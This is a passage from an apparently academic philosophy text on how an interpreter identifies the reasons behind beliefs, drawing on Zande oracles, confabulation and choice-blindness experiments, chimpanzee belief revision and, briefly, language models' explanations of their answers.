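Suppose that he is in a hurry and accuses his neighbour after only one fowl. Other Azande would say that he had no right to be so sure. If his standard is whatever satisfies him at the time, he is still justified, but then he could never fail to meet it. A better standard is what he would accept on reflection. If a friend reminded him about the second fowl, he would probably admit that he should have used one. An interpreter who thinks that benge is useless can still see the difference between the careful man and the careless one, and she would miss it if she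 only called them both unjustified.

In the Linda problem, a student who meant that Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller agreed with most of her fellow students. But she would probably also accept the conjunction rule if someone stated it in general terms, so an interpreter can criticise her answer by a standard of her own. Her community's standard is harder to identify, because most students' answers conflict with what their statistics teachers tell them to do. Even among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 per cent rated the conjunction as more likely.

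A Zande interpreter could also judge Evans-Pritchard, who by Zande standards was ignoring excellent evidence. While living among the Azande, he settled his household's affairs by the oracle, and he wrote that it was as satisfactory a method as any he knew. He had watched it convict people of witchcraft, yet he still believed that there were no witches.

One side might still be able to give the other a reason to reconsider. The Azande reject a verdict when the results from the two fowls conflict, so they already care whether the oracle is consistent. They could ask it about things they can check, such as whether a covered pot contains grain, and count how often it is right. If it did no better than guessing, they might say that a witch had interfered every time. But they would then have to explain why witches never seem to spoil the verdicts they rely on.

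## Shoppers, swapped photographs and people's reports of their own reasons

People may not know what their beliefs rest on, even when they feel sure that they do. Asking them is the simplest way to find out, but because their answers may be wrong, an interpreter may also need to take away the lawyer's cards.

### What a speaker can be presumed to know

We normally presume that people are right when they say what they believe, but not when they say what someone else believes. Davidson asked what explains this difference in "First Person Authority" (1984). *Davidson on Self-Knowledge* sets out his reasoning, which uses the example of a speaker who believes that Wagner died happy.

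Suppose Greta says "Wagner died happy", and both she and her interpreter know that she holds this sentence true. Anyone who also knows what she means by it knows what she believes. Greta knows what she means, but her interpreter may not, because for all he knows she uses "happy" to mean "rich". She therefore has an assurance about her own belief that he lacks.

Davidson still had to explain why Greta knows what she means. Many commentators take him to say that she can always state the meaning of her sentence by repeating it, saying that "Wagner died happy" is true if and only if Wagner died happy. *Davidson on Self-Knowledge* objects that this isn't enough. Someone who knows no Spanish can correctly say that "Está lloviendo" means está lloviendo without knowing what it means.

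Gross (2012), *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, reads Davidson as relying mainly on a presumption that interpreters have to make, that speakers generally know what their own words mean. If Greta had no grasp of what she meant, there would be nothing for her interpreter to find out. Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig reply that having to assume something doesn't explain why it is true. That seems right, but an interpreter can rely on the presumption without being able to explain why it is true. It is only a presumption, since Davidson accepted that other people's evidence can sometimes show that a speaker is wrong about her own mind.

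This argument doesn't give Greta the same authority about why she believes that Wagner died happy. She may have read it in a biography, or she may love his operas and want him to have been happy. She can know what she means and believes without knowing which of these explains her belief, and her interpreter can understand her even if she is wrong about it. Davidson had already allowed in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" that someone with two motives, only one of which he likes to admit, may be wrong about which of them made him act. If an operative reason is a cause, Greta is making a causal claim when she says what her reason is, and knowing what her words mean doesn't tell her whether the claim is true.

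### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices. In their best-known experiment, which they presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left.

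When asked why they had chosen a pair, people cited its quality, and nobody mentioned its position. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have had an effect, almost everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. The researchers had been trying, unsuccessfully, to vary the smell of the clothes, and hadn't set out to study position.

If position had made no difference, about 13 of the 52 people would still have chosen the right-hand pair. So the experiment shows that position influenced some of the shoppers, but not which ones. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that people in their studies may often have been right that something else influenced them more. They also allow that some may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

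Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object that position may not have directly caused the shoppers' choices. Shoppers may have looked at the stockings from left to right, following the rule of preferring the next pair if it was as good as the last. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves suggested that shoppers might habitually wait to choose until they had seen everything. On this account, a shopper chose by comparing quality, and position mattered only because it determined which pair she looked at last. An experimenter could test this by asking half the shoppers to start from the right. Those shoppers should then favour the leftmost pair.

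If Newell and Shanks are right, a shopper who cited quality was partly correct. She did compare the stockings for quality, but she reported that the last pair was better when she had found only that it was no worse than the others. She also denied that position had any effect, though it had affected her choice through the order in which she looked. In *Restrictive and dynamic conceptions of the unconscious*, Ingram and Prochownik (2014) call the distinction between distant and immediate influences a weak point in Newell and Shanks's argument, and say that the distinction doesn't eliminate unconscious influences on decisions. Their reply is fair if the question is whether the shopper knew everything that influenced her.

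An interpreter looking for the shopper's operative reason is asking a narrower question. Position can't be that reason, because she didn't regard being on the right as a point in a stocking's favour. Position is more like the brain lesion in Sylvan's example, which explains a woman's beliefs without being her reason for them. Suppose the last pair seemed to have a finer weave because the shopper saw it last. Then she chose it for its apparent weave, just as she said, although she didn't know why the weave seemed finer. The experiment can't rule this out, since it measured only which pair people chose and what they said about it.

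A philosopher commenting on Newell and Shanks asks why none of the shoppers reported following a rule if they did follow one. The philosopher suggests that the experiment prompted them to confabulate, which means sincerely giving a false account of oneself. The stockings were identical, so there was no good reason to prefer one pair, and any such reason a shopper gave was bound to be wrong. Concluding from this that people can't report reasons when they have them would be a mistake, like judging human colour vision by how well it works in the dark.

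This is a strong objection to applying the result to Ruth, who heard testimony that did favour one side. It has less force against another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, in which students watched one of two interviews with the same college teacher, who had a European accent. In one he was warm and enthusiastic, and in the other rigid and distrustful. Most of those who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. These features hardly differed between the interviews, so his manner must have affected how students judged them. But students who saw the cold version said that his accent, looks and mannerisms had made them like him less, and denied that disliking him had affected how they judged these features. His cold manner gave them a good reason to dislike him, but they still seem to have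 reversed cause and effect.

Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so we can't infer from their results how often people are wrong in ordinary life. They add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

### Guessing one's own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson propose that when people explain their own reactions, they judge which causes would be plausible rather than observe what influenced them. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may have asked himself why people generally enjoy parties, and then checked only that his worst enemies hadn't been there.

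Researchers can test this idea by comparing participants' reports with the guesses of observers who have only read a description of the situation. Johansson et al. (2006) explain in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* that if participants are consistently more accurate than observers about why they acted as they did, the participants must have a source of information that observers lack.

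Nisbett and Nancy Bellows carried out such a comparison. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five factors: whether the file said that the applicant was attractive, that she was academically excellent, that she had spilled coffee during the interview and that she had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, and said how each factor had affected each judgment. Observers who had seen no file estimated how the same factors would affect their own judgments.

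The table gives the correlations between the average answers, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match.

| Judgment | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were very accurate about what had affected their judgments of intelligence, but the observers were equally accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. Most people know that good grades make someone seem intelligent. For the other three judgments, the readers' reports were close to useless, and the observers made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups used the same general theory of what influences people. If so, the readers were interpreting themselves much as they would interpret a stranger.

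The figures are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Each correlation compares only five pairs of averages, one for each factor, so a single unusual factor could change it a great deal. Averages also hide differences between readers. If one woman gave weight to the spilled coffee and another ignored it, and each knew what she had done, the averages would not show that either knew. Other psychologists later objected to the statistics, reanalysed the data and found clear evidence that readers did have access to what influenced them.

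Agreement with observers also doesn't prove that someone is guessing. When Ruth says that the alibi convinced her, she may be remembering that it did, even though anyone who attended the trial could have guessed the same. The observers may even have based their guesses on what they had noticed about their own minds. Nisbett and Wilson want to count a person as aware of an influence only if her report is more accurate than an observer's. This requirement makes sense for an experiment meant to prove that people have privileged access, but it is too strict as a definition of awareness, because it implies that Ruth stops being aware of her reasons once other people can guess them as accurately as she can report them.

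The possibility that people interpret themselves in this way still matters to an interpreter, because they may attribute reasons to themselves by the same projection she uses to attribute reasons to them. Suppose she thinks the alibi convinced Ruth, and Ruth agrees. Ruth seems best placed to know, but if she has only asked herself what would convince a sensible juror, she has used the same assumption as the interpreter, and her agreement adds little evidence.

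None of this conflicts with first-person authority as Davidson described it. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know far more than observers do about their own sensations, plans and evaluations, and about what they were attending to. They deny only that people have the same access to how these things affect one another.

### Swapped photographs

A shopper who mentioned a fine weave could at least have been describing how the stockings seemed to her when she chose. In 2005 the Swedish researchers Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues got people to explain choices they hadn't made. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, who later repeated the experiment with a change, describe it in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings* (2013).

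Each of 120 participants saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. After six of the choices, the experimenter handed the participant a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of these cases, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

Participants who noticed one swap became suspicious and were more likely to notice the next. The researchers therefore also calculated detection rates excluding all trials after a participant's first detection.

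| | Swaps detected, all trials | Swaps detected, without later trials |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 13% | 8.2% |
| Immediately or when questioned afterwards | 26% | 20.4% |
| With two or five seconds to choose | 20% | 16.6% |
| With unlimited time to choose | 36% | 28% |

On the corrected figures, participants never noticed about 80 per cent of the swaps, and they explained why they had chosen the face in front of them. The researchers called this choice blindness. Participants were no better at noticing when the two faces were less alike. In a second experiment, 80 participants detected 27.5 per cent of the swaps. *Magic at the marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010) extended the method to supermarket shoppers, who tasted jam and smelled tea. People may miss the swaps partly because they trust the experimenter, but Vogel's Lund University thesis reports that participants miss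 false feedback even when told to look for it.

Suppose a man chooses a photograph of a woman with short hair, is handed one of a woman with long hair instead, and says he chose her for her long hair. Unlike in the stockings case, the interpreter can be sure that long hair wasn't his reason, because the woman he chose has short hair.

But the long hair may still be the man's reason for liking the face now. He may have come to prefer this woman for her long hair when he looked at the photograph again, believing it was the one he had picked. In that case he is mistaken only about the past. So it matters whether the interpreter asks him why he chose the face or why he likes it. This distinction matters for beliefs too, because someone can keep a belief but change his reason for it, as the admirer of Neruda did.

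Johansson and colleagues compared what people said about swapped and unswapped photographs, and found no significant difference in how certain, specific or emotional their explanations were. They drew the broader conclusion that even when there is no swap, people report what they believe they did and not how they actually chose. This doesn't follow, because a witness who misremembers a car as red may sound just like one who remembers it correctly, and we don't conclude that the second witness is making it up. The finding does mean that an interpreter can't pick out the mistaken reports by listening for hesitation or vagueness.

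*Refining our understanding of Choice Blindness* (2015) links confabulation to gaps in memory. On this view, participants who remember the important features of the face they chose don't invent reasons for choosing the face they rejected. That would explain why some people notice the swaps. If people who took as long as they liked remembered the faces better, it would also fit their higher detection rate.

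### Helping people to remember a choice

Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment with the same faces and unlimited time to choose. For two of each participant's three swaps, they handed over the rejected photograph and asked for reasons, as Johansson and Hall's team had done. For the other, they gave the participant the photograph face down and began an interview.

The interviewer tried to take the participant back to the moment of choosing by asking what he saw, heard and felt when it began. Petitmengin and colleagues compare this to remembering your first thought this morning, which you can probably do only by imagining yourself back in bed. If the participant started talking generally about what he liked in a face, the interviewer brought him back to that one choice. With this help, participants detected the swap in 80 per cent of cases. Without it, their results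 were similar to those in the original experiment, in which people with unlimited time detected 36 per cent.

Petitmengin and colleagues conclude from this impressive improvement that people can gain access to their decision processes if they learn how. But detecting a swap only requires a participant to remember which face he chose. The guided participants had spent the interview going over their choice with the photograph face down, so they may simply have remembered the face better. Someone could remember that he had chosen the woman with short hair and still be wrong about whether he chose her for her hair. To show that the interviews reveal people's actual reasons, the experimenters would need to know those reasons independently. The commentary on Newell and Shanks makes the same point about testing introspection in general, since it is hard to set up a situation in which someone has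 a reason that the experimenter already knows.

### Justified beliefs with the wrong reasons attached

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection against the conclusions people have drawn from the stockings experiment. It argues that researchers have confused a mental process with its psychological causes, and that we should expect to introspect only the process. It also argues that they have confused introspection with reasoning and with looking back on what one did. A shopper may have been well aware of comparing two weaves as she did it, even if she later gave a poor explanation of why she preferred one.

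This may well be a successful defense of introspection, but it doesn't help an interpreter much. She asks people about their reasons after they have formed their beliefs, so she depends on their memory and reasoning anyway. If a reason must cause or sustain a belief, she is also asking about the kind of fact that, according to the article, people can't be expected to introspect.

Suppose Ruth's belief that the defendant is innocent rests on his alibi, but she tells a friend that his honest face convinced her. She has read that jurors go by faces and assumes that she did too. Her report is false, but her belief is justified because the alibi sustains it and is good evidence. Another juror, who believes the defendant is innocent out of hope, may say that the alibi convinced him, because that is what a sensible juror would say. His belief is unjustified even though the reason he gives is excellent.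 An interpreter who took both jurors at their word would wrongly conclude that his belief is justified and Ruth's is not.

Ruth has two beliefs, one about the defendant and one about herself, and the second may be justified even though it is false. If she has good evidence that jurors go by faces and no clear memory of being convinced, she may reasonably think she did the same. A reliabilist would ask how often people get such things right by applying a general theory. Nisbett and Bellows's results suggest that this depends on the subject, since their readers were very good at identifying what influenced their judgments of intelligence but bad at identifying what influenced their liking.

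Her mistake about herself need not trouble an internalist either. An internalist who cares about what Ruth can reach by reflection will ask whether she can recall the testimony and see that it supports her belief. She can do both without knowing that the testimony convinced her. The mistake matters more on Leite's view that people can make a reason theirs by sincerely offering it, because Ruth may have replaced a good reason with a bad one just by answering her friend.

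It could also do harm later. If Ruth learns that faces are a poor guide to honesty, she may conclude that she has no good reason to think the defendant innocent and give up a belief that was justified all along. The hopeful juror, who thinks his belief rests on the alibi, will see no need to reconsider.

People's reports are better evidence of which reasons they have and think are good than of which reasons their beliefs are based on. When the hopeful juror cites the alibi, the interpreter learns that he knows about it and sees that it favours the defendant. That is enough to suggest that he has propositional justification, but not that his belief is based on the alibi.

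The interpreter learns more from some reports than from others. If Colin admits that he was undecided until he read his horoscope, he gives a reason that few observers would have guessed and most jurors would be embarrassed to give, so he probably didn't arrive at it by asking himself what usually convinces a juror. He could still be wrong, since a superstitious man may credit his horoscope with a decision he was about to make anyway. But the interpreter learns something from his answer that she couldn't have supplied herself. If Ruth had cited the alibi, she would have given the answer the interpreter already expected.

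## Chimpanzees that change their choices when evidence changes

An animal gives an interpreter no account of its reasons, true or false, so she has to work from what it does. Davidson thought that a creature without language has no beliefs for her to find.

### The dog at the wrong tree

In "Thoughtless Brutes" (1973), the American philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing a neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and climbs a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve, so it rears up against the oak, paws at the trunk and barks into the branches. Malcolm remarked that we would naturally say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

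Davidson disagreed in "Rational Animals" (1982). Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. Davidson saw no way to decide whether the dog thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. He held that to believe anything about a tree, a creature needs many general beliefs about trees, for instance that they grow, need water and burn. No particular belief is essential, but without a good number of them there is no reason to say that the creature is thinking about a tree, and the dog gives little sign of having them.

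Hans-Johann Glock takes this argument seriously in "Animals, Thoughts and Concepts" (2000), but argues that it still allows animals simple thoughts. This seems right. The word "oak" probably implies more than the dog thinks, but that doesn't show that the dog thinks nothing. Davidson's own rule is that when several interpretations fit a speaker equally well, the speaker believes what those interpretations share. By that rule, the dog believes what the good interpretations of its barking share, which is roughly that the cat is up there.

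Davidson's other argument starts from surprise. If he believes there is a coin in his pocket and finds the pocket empty, he is surprised because he realises his belief was false. He concluded that nobody can have beliefs without the idea that a belief can be mistaken. He thought creatures get this idea by talking to one another about a world they share (his idea of triangulation again), though he admitted he couldn't prove there was no other way. On this view, as Eelink explains in *Davidson on belief, truth, and the sceptic* (2014), a creature that had never communicated with anyone couldn't think.

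Glock finds this argument unconvincing. If the dog sees the cat in the maple, it will leave the oak. The dog has then corrected a mistake, and it is hard to see why it must also have thought about mistakes. In "Interpreting Autism" (2002), Kristin Andrews objects to another part of the argument. She cites psychologists' claims that some autistic people use language but can't interpret other people's minds. If the claims are true, a person can speak without being an interpreter, and Davidson was wrong to suppose that language requires the concept of belief.

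### Rattles, crumbs and pieces of apple

The dog would leave the oak at almost any sign of a cat in a maple. To find out what an animal's choice depends on, a researcher has to control what it learns and when. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues did this with chimpanzees at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda and reported the results in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (*Science*, 2025). They ran five experiments with 15 to 23 animals in each, according to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*.

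In the first two experiments, an experimenter hid food in one of two boxes and gave the chimpanzee a clue that it was in one of them. After the chimpanzee chose a box, the experimenter gave it a clue that the food was in the other box and let it choose again. The researchers treated seeing the food as the strongest clue, hearing it rattle when someone shook the box as weaker, and seeing traces such as crumbs as weaker still. So a rattle was the weaker clue when the chimpanzee could see food in the other box, and the stronger clue when the other box only had crumbs beside it.

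The chimpanzees tended to keep their first choice when the stronger clue came first, and to switch when it came second. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract about this research, reports that 15 animals took part in these experiments. In either experiment, an effect this large would have occurred by chance less than once in a thousand times if the order of the clues had made no difference.

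A formal model of rational belief revision predicted this behavior. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a chimpanzee starts with even odds on boxes A and B, seeing food in a box multiplies the odds on that box by nine, and hearing a rattle from it multiplies them by three. Once the chimpanzee has seen food in A and heard a rattle from B, the odds are three to one on A, whichever clue came first. So a chimpanzee that saw the food first should stay with A, and one that heard the rattle first should switch from B to A.

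The third experiment used three boxes, with a strong clue to one, a weak clue to another and no clue to the last. The experimenter took away the box with the strong clue before the chimpanzee could choose. Most chimpanzees then chose the box with the weak clue, so they hadn't considered only the box with the strong clue.

In the fourth experiment, the chimpanzees had clues about both boxes. The experimenter then either shook the box with the weaker clue again or let the animal hear her drop a second piece of food into it. The chimpanzees switched to that box more often after hearing the food drop than after the repeated rattle. The researchers concluded that chimpanzees can tell new evidence from evidence they already have. But there may be a less interesting explanation, because the second piece of food also makes the box a better prize. An animal might switch because it thinks food is more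 likely to be there or because it expects more of it, and Ramsey had the same problem with bets.

The fifth experiment is the most informative. In one version, a chimpanzee heard a box rattle and saw a trail of peanuts leading to the other box, and it usually chose the box that rattled. The experimenter then took out of that box either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which couldn't. In the other version, the chimpanzee chose a box because it saw an apple through blurry glass. The experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it or a completely transparent screen.

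The chimpanzees switched significantly more often after the stone or the picture than after the leaf or the clear screen. The conference abstract reports 22 animals in this experiment and no sign that the effect differed between sounds and pictures. In *The evolution of rationality*, Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, told Krywko (2025) that the animals followed the evidence in about 80 per cent of cases and that about 18 of 20 individuals showed the expected pattern.

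### Taking away the ground for a choice

The interpreter of Lehrer's lawyer wanted to take away the cards and see whether the lawyer still held his belief. Researchers can use the stone to run a similar test on a chimpanzee. If the chimpanzee gives up the box when it sees that the stone made the noise, but keeps it when it sees a leaf, its choice depended on the noise.

The chimpanzee heard the same rattle in both conditions. If the rattle had merely triggered a habit of reaching towards rattling boxes, the stone should have made no more difference than the leaf. Instead, the rattle seems to have influenced the animal's choice only as long as food was the likely cause of the noise. That makes the rattle a much better candidate for an operative reason than the thunder that made a man trip and see lightning.

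Chimpanzees are easier to interpret than the shoppers or the jurors in one respect, because they don't give explanations that the interpreter has to separate from their actual reasons. But she still can't tell why a chimpanzee made any single choice. The result is a difference in how often the animals switched, and a chimpanzee that switched after seeing a stone might also have switched after seeing a leaf, out of restlessness. She can be more confident about an animal that shows the pattern many times.

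### What simpler rules predict

Animals can often get the right answer by following a rule that has little to do with weighing evidence. The table compares some simple rules with what the chimpanzees did.

| Rule | Stronger clue first | Weaker clue first | Best box removed | Stone or leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first choice | Stay | Stay | No prediction | No difference |
| Go to the box with the latest clue | Switch | Switch | No prediction | No difference |
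| Go to the box with the most attractive clue | Stay | Switch | Weak clue | No difference |
| Leave a box if a stone comes out of it | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | Switch after the stone |
| *What most chimpanzees did* | *Stay* | *Switch* | *Weak clue* | *Switch more after the stone* |

The third rule accounts for the first three experiments. An animal could follow it if the sight of food simply attracted it more than a rattle did, and a rattle more than crumbs. Engelmann concedes that many other animals would probably pass the first two tests. Cathal O'Madagain, a cognitive scientist who took no part in the research, told Live Science in *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence* that the fifth experiment shows a kind of rationality that the first two don't.

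The fourth rule accounts for the stone. Chimpanzees eat leaves, so they may also have found the leaf more encouraging for reasons unrelated to the noise. The version with the picture helps to exclude this kind of explanation, because a picture of an apple looks more like food than a clear screen does, and an animal drawn to anything resembling food should have stayed. A defender of simple rules would have to add another one for pictures. Two unrelated rules that happen to fit the results are less plausible than a single sensitivity to what caused the clue.

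Learning during the experiment is harder to rule out. If a box that has produced a stone never turns out to contain food, an animal may learn to avoid such boxes without connecting the stone with the rattle. In *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring when a hidden breadstick is intact or broken*, only one of 12 apes showed any sign of working out what the hidden part of a breadstick was like. A few more passed in later experiments, but the researchers acknowledge that they could have picked up some other strategy along the way. The first choice an animal makes after seeing a stone is therefore the most informative. It would also help to show a stone to animals that had chosen a box because of crumbs. A stone doesn't explain crumbs away, so an animal that was tracking causes should be less inclined to abandon the box.

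### Thoughts about evidence and thoughts about stones

The researchers make the larger claim that chimpanzees represent their evidence and reflect on it. In *Nonverbal Rationality?*, Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of defeater. An overriding defeater is evidence that a belief is false, as when someone who thinks there are apples in the cupboard looks and finds none. An undermining defeater only suggests that something was wrong with the grounds for the belief. Someone who learns that there was a hallucinogenic pill in her coffee has reason to doubt that she saw apples, but no reason to think that there aren't any. Blakey and colleagues argue that to respond to an undermining defeater, a creature must identify its evidence as evidence and judge that it may be misleading, and that this is a basic form of reflection.

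The stone looks like an undermining defeater, since food could still be in the box. But the chimpanzee may not need to think about evidence to respond to it. It could think that the thing in the box was food, see a stone come out, and now think that the thing in the box was a stone. These thoughts about the box require the animal to remember the noise and connect it with a cause, but not to think about why it believed anything. Engelmann (2025) argues that the animals explicitly represent the causal connection between evidence and hypothesis. They do seem sensitive to it, but a person can follow a causal connection between a stone and a noise without regarding the noise as her evidence.

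Blakey and colleagues designed a test on which success would be harder to explain by this simpler account. They had 36 two-year-old children, 39 dogs and 21 pigs watch people indicate which of two screens had a reward behind it. One person was always right and the other was right half the time. Both then switched to a different kind of signal, for instance from crouching by a screen to making a sound. A subject that had judged the second person unreliable should have distrusted that person's new signal before learning anything about what was behind the screen.

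The children and the animals followed the unreliable person no less than the reliable one, though they followed both less in later trials. Some of them may have followed the unreliable person without thinking he was worth following. With two screens, following someone who is right half the time is no worse than guessing, so a dog that recognized he was unreliable would have gained little by choosing the other screen. *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence* reports that adults do distinguish between such sources.

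Niederl also challenges the use of undermining defeaters to test animals for rationality, and suggests that researchers study how animals respond to higher-order reasons more broadly. For example, he proposes testing whether animals can learn from others that some evidence is misleading.

Chimpanzees may come closer to having the idea of a mistake, as Davidson required. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, let chimpanzees choose between two cups and then offered them a smaller but certain reward instead, much like the choice between a bet on rain and 40 euros for certain. The chimpanzees accepted the certain reward more often when they couldn't see where the food went. In another experiment, the number of possible hiding places had a similar effect.

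These choices are good evidence that chimpanzees are more confident in some guesses than in others. Davidson could reply that being less confident isn't the same as thinking "I may be wrong". That is true, but it makes his requirement look more like a condition for thinking about beliefs than for having them.

He might have been more interested in how chimpanzees respond to one another. The conference abstract describes another experiment with 22 animals, in which each chimpanzee chose a box and then saw a competitor choose the other one. The chimpanzee could see whether the competitor had evidence, though not always what it was. Chimpanzees changed their choice more often when they had no evidence and the competitor had strong evidence than when they had strong evidence and the competitor had none. The result is only just significant by the usual standard, and the chimpanzee's own evidence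 varied along with the competitor's. A chimpanzee that knew it was guessing might give up its choice easily, whatever it thought about the competitor's evidence.

### What the researchers supply

The researchers had to make assumptions about the chimpanzees, just as Kurt's interpreter did about him. They assumed that the animals wanted the food, which is likely with apples, and that they wanted it as much on the second choice as on the first. They also assumed that the animals had noticed and remembered the clues. The control conditions give these assumptions some support, because a chimpanzee that reliably stays with its box after seeing a leaf probably hasn't lost interest or forgotten which box rattled.

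These assumptions matter more when an animal chooses wrongly. If about 80 per cent of choices followed the evidence, then in the other 20 per cent the chimpanzee may have weighed the clues badly, looked away at the wrong moment or wanted to try the other box. An interpreter who attributes every good choice to reasoning and every bad one to distraction is using charity, and her finding that chimpanzees are rational will depend partly on it.

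The interpreter also ranks the clues. The researchers classed sight as strong evidence and crumbs as weak, and found that the chimpanzees' choices matched this ranking. If the animals had consistently preferred rattles to the sight of food, the researchers could have concluded that chimpanzees revise their beliefs irrationally, or that they revise them perfectly well but trust hearing more than sight. They couldn't have told which from the choices alone. To call one clue better evidence than another, the interpreter has to know how often each leads to food, and she can find that out without watching any chimpanzees.

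It is even less clear what the animals believe. Christopher Krupenye, who studies animal minds, said he was agnostic about this in the Scientific American article *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*. It is uncertain how a chimpanzee without language could represent the thought that a box probably contains an apple because it rattled, and it may think mostly in pictures. The interpreter's sentence about the apple describes the chimpanzee's state in words that the chimpanzee couldn't use. She can still be right about what the state depends on, just as she could be right that Kurt took the barometer seriously even if she didn't know his exact odds on rain.

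### Would a chimpanzee be justified?

Suppose a chimpanzee believes there is food in a box because it heard a rattle. A reliabilist will ask how often rattling boxes contain food. They may nearly always have contained food in the animal's past, but much less often in an experiment where researchers put stones in many of the boxes, so the generality problem arises again. If the reliabilist counts the animal's whole life, its belief is probably justified until the stone appears.

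If the chimpanzee still believed the food was there after seeing the stone, it would be relying on its hearing and memory, which are as reliable as before. Goldman foresaw cases like this and added the condition that a belief is justified only if the believer has no other reliable process available that would have led it to give up the belief. Most of the chimpanzees gave up their choice, which suggests that they had such a process and used it. A chimpanzee that kept its belief would be unjustified only if it had the same ability.

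An internalist who counts everything in a creature's mental life can also call the chimpanzee justified, since it heard the rattle and responded sensibly to the stone. An internalist who requires the chimpanzee to reach its reasons by reflection would need better evidence that chimpanzees reflect. Blakey and colleagues name Matthew Boyle and Christine Korsgaard among the philosophers who set the standard for rationality this high, and point out that it would exclude young children too. Leite's view also seems to exclude chimpanzees, because they can't defend a belief when someone challenges it. On Turri's view they can be justified, because the way they use the rattle as evidence manifests an ability.

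The blog post *McDowell on rational animals* (2010) defends a position between these. It argues that a transitive inference, such as from "A beats B" and "B beats C" to "A beats C", can give a monkey a reason for its conclusion even if the monkey lacks the concepts to recognise that the inference is good. This fits the chimpanzees well. A stone that comes out of a rattling box is a reason to look elsewhere, and an animal can respond to that reason without being able to think of it as a reason.

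Davidson would say that the question of justification doesn't arise, because there is no belief to assess. Someone who rejects his argument can also ask whether Malcolm's dog is justified. The dog saw the cat run straight at the oak and didn't see it go anywhere else, so by the less demanding standards it may be justified in believing that the cat went up the oak, even though the cat didn't.

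## Language models and the reasons they give for their answers

Chimpanzees respond to evidence but can't explain their choices. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will produce an explanation for almost any answer, and it usually sounds like one a sensible person would give. But an interpreter can't assume the explanation has anything to do with how the model arrived at the answer.

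*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) describes how language models work. A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. It recalculates these lists in many layers, so that the numbers for each token reflect the tokens before it. It then gives every possible next token a probability. The program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Engineers first train the model to predict existing text more accurately, then to produce responses that people or other AI systems rate highly.

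This description doesn't mention beliefs or reasons, but neither would a description of Ruth's neurons, so it doesn't settle whether a model has any beliefs for an interpreter to find.

### Who is Marion Starlight?

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written without believing any of it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view bibliotechnism and partly defend it. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to him because the biographer did, even if someone made the copy by accident. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model's sentences, including ones nobody has written before, can borrow their meaning from its training text in a similar way.

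New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and give true facts under the new name. It wrote that "Marion Starlight" played a critical role in the French Revolution, had a part in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think the name refers to Robespierre. Presumably nobody had ever called him that, so the name's reference can't come from the training text. Perhaps it comes from the intentions of the user who wrote the prompt, but they think the name would still have referred to Robespierre if a machine had generated the same prompt by chance.

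A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 intended the name to refer to Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald point out that if interpretationism is true, a model has beliefs, desires and intentions as long as attributing them to it explains its behaviour well enough, whatever its inner workings and whether or not it is conscious. They don't claim that interpretationism is true, but they argue that anyone who thinks it might be should, given explanations like this one, become more confident that models have beliefs.

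To fit a system's behaviour well, an explanation has to be simpler than the alternatives and predict what the system would do in many situations that haven't come up. A plausible story about one output isn't enough. Gravity is a better explanation of why an apple falls than a desire to reach the ground, because it gives us better predictions about apples.

By this standard, the evidence about Marion Starlight is rather weak. Louis de Saint-Just also served on the Committee and went to the guillotine on the same day as Robespierre, so the description fits him fairly well too. A reader who is sure that GPT-4 meant Robespierre assumes that it had settled on one person. She could test this by continuing the conversation many times from the same point and asking where Marion Starlight was born. If GPT-4 sometimes answered Arras, where Robespierre was born, and sometimes Decize, where Saint-Just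 was born, the claim that it had meant Robespierre all along would explain its answers poorly.

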